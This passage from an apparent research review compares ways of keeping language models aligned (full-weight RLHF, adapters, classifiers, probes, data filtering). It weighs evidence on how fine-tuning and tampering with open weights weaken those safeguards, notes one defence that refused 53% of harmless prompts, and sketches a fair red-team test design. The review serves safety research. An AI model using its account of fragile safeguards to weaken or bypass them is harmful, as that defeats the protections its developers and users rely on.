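The adapter lowered two of the five scores by about eight points, even though Meta's aligned weights stayed frozen. The drop on contextual HarmBench was only five of 62 prompts, but the one on Sorry-Bench is better supported. Freezing the original weights makes the damage reversible but doesn't prevent it. The WildJailbreak score rose sharply, for reasons the researchers don't explain, and the 3.6-point fall on standard HarmBench that they report in the text doesn't appear in their tables. The experiment suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken alignment, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

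Their medical and finance models are weaker evidence. The researchers say that specialised training eroded the safety of both, but both refused more often on AdvBench than the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B did. Their low refusal rates alone don't show that these models were ever safer.

A provider that aligns its model with full-weight RLHF or a merged adapter has to test each customer's fine-tuned version and, if necessary, align it again. If the provider keeps alignment in a separate adapter, it can freeze that adapter while training another for the customer. But the model adds both adapters' changes in the same layers, so the customer's adapter may offset some of the alignment adapter's effect. LambdaMix's adapters combined well only after joint training, which would be impractical to repeat for every customer.

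A module outside the model avoids this interference. AlignBeam repaired the two losses in the wealth-management model, although it also undid the gain on WildJailbreak and made the model refuse 53% of one set of harmless prompts. A classifier that reads only text is easier to reuse, because fine-tuning doesn't change how it works. A linear probe is more fragile because it reads the model's activations, and fine-tuning can change what those activations mean. The provider should therefore retest the probe on every customer's version.

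### When the adversary has the weights

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without a detached module, so such a module helps users who want a safer system but doesn't restrain anyone else. A separate adapter has the same weakness. A developer who publishes an adapter-aligned model should therefore merge the adapter into the model first and keep the pretrained weights and adapter file private. After that, adapter RLHF and full-weight RLHF face the same threat.

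The evidence suggests that trained-in safeguards hold up poorly against tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) compares 21 open-weight models, including versions with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering and finds that current defences applied during alignment are "largely unsuccessful" under systematic testing. Ordinary post-training doesn't reliably help either. Pretrained and post-trained versions may differ in tamper resistance, but the difference ran in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Earlier papers were hard to compare because they used different attacks, assumptions and measures, so a safeguard that looked durable in one of them may have faced a weak test.

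Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data may work better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filtering information about dual-use biology out of the pretraining data. The resulting models appeared to resist a larger amount of adversarial fine-tuning than earlier papers had tried against their own safeguards. The comparison is rough because the models, data and training settings differed, and because it uses the amount of fine-tuning each paper ran rather than the amount an attacker would need to break the safeguards.

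The result fits the earlier distinction between bringing out an ability and creating one, since a model that refuses to discuss a subject may still contain knowledge of it. However, only the developer who pretrains the model can use filtering, and it suits specialised knowledge that few users need. No filter could stop a model from being rude, flattering or careless with medical advice, so filtering can only complement preference training.

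The choice among the three approaches matters least for open-weight developers. Whether they train all the weights or merge an adapter, others can modify the published model and weaken its alignment. If misuse of a particular ability would be dangerous, developers should decide whether to include that ability before deciding how to align the model.

### Attacking all the approaches on one model

Two studies came fairly close to testing the approaches under the same conditions. Chawla and colleagues compared a trained model, a guide and a classifier on Llama 3.1 8B, but they used existing prompts, and their adapter was a customer's fine-tune rather than one trained with RLHF. Luo and colleagues tested RLHF, copied weights and a detached classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the same 17 models. The classifier raised the average rate of successful defences only from 34.4% to 37%, compared with 54.5%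 for RLHF. This is hard to reconcile with Llama Guard's near-perfect AdvBench scores in Chawla and colleagues' study, so the result may depend heavily on how the researchers set up the classifier. Luo and colleagues also didn't compare adapter RLHF with full-weight RLHF.

A fair test would start from one supervised model and use the same preference data for full-weight RLHF, adapter RLHF and a corrector. It would test the RLHF adapter both merged into the model's weights and kept separate. Researchers could then add a classifier trained on the same list of forbidden content to each version, to see whether the defences overlap or add to one another. Before any attacks, they would adjust every system to refuse the same share of harmless requests, because a system might otherwise score best simply by refusing more.

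In a fair comparison, attackers would have equal time with each system and be allowed to adapt to it, because testing only with prompts that defeated older models would favour any new defence. To test resistance to fine-tuning, researchers would train each version on the same ordinary customer data and on data from testers trying to weaken it. For open weights, they would have to count leaving out a component as a successful attack, and publish results for stronger tampering only in a form that doesn't help anyone repeat it.

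Rare failures would be the hardest to compare. Suppose one system has ten high-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts and another has five. To distinguish them with reasonable confidence, testers would need about 2.4 million attempts on each, enough to expect 24 failures from one and 12 from the other. At the pace of Anthropic's latest test, that would take about 21,000 hours per system. Researchers would probably have to use automated attacks or count partial successes, then have people check whether the systems that did best by those measures also resisted the most serious attacks.
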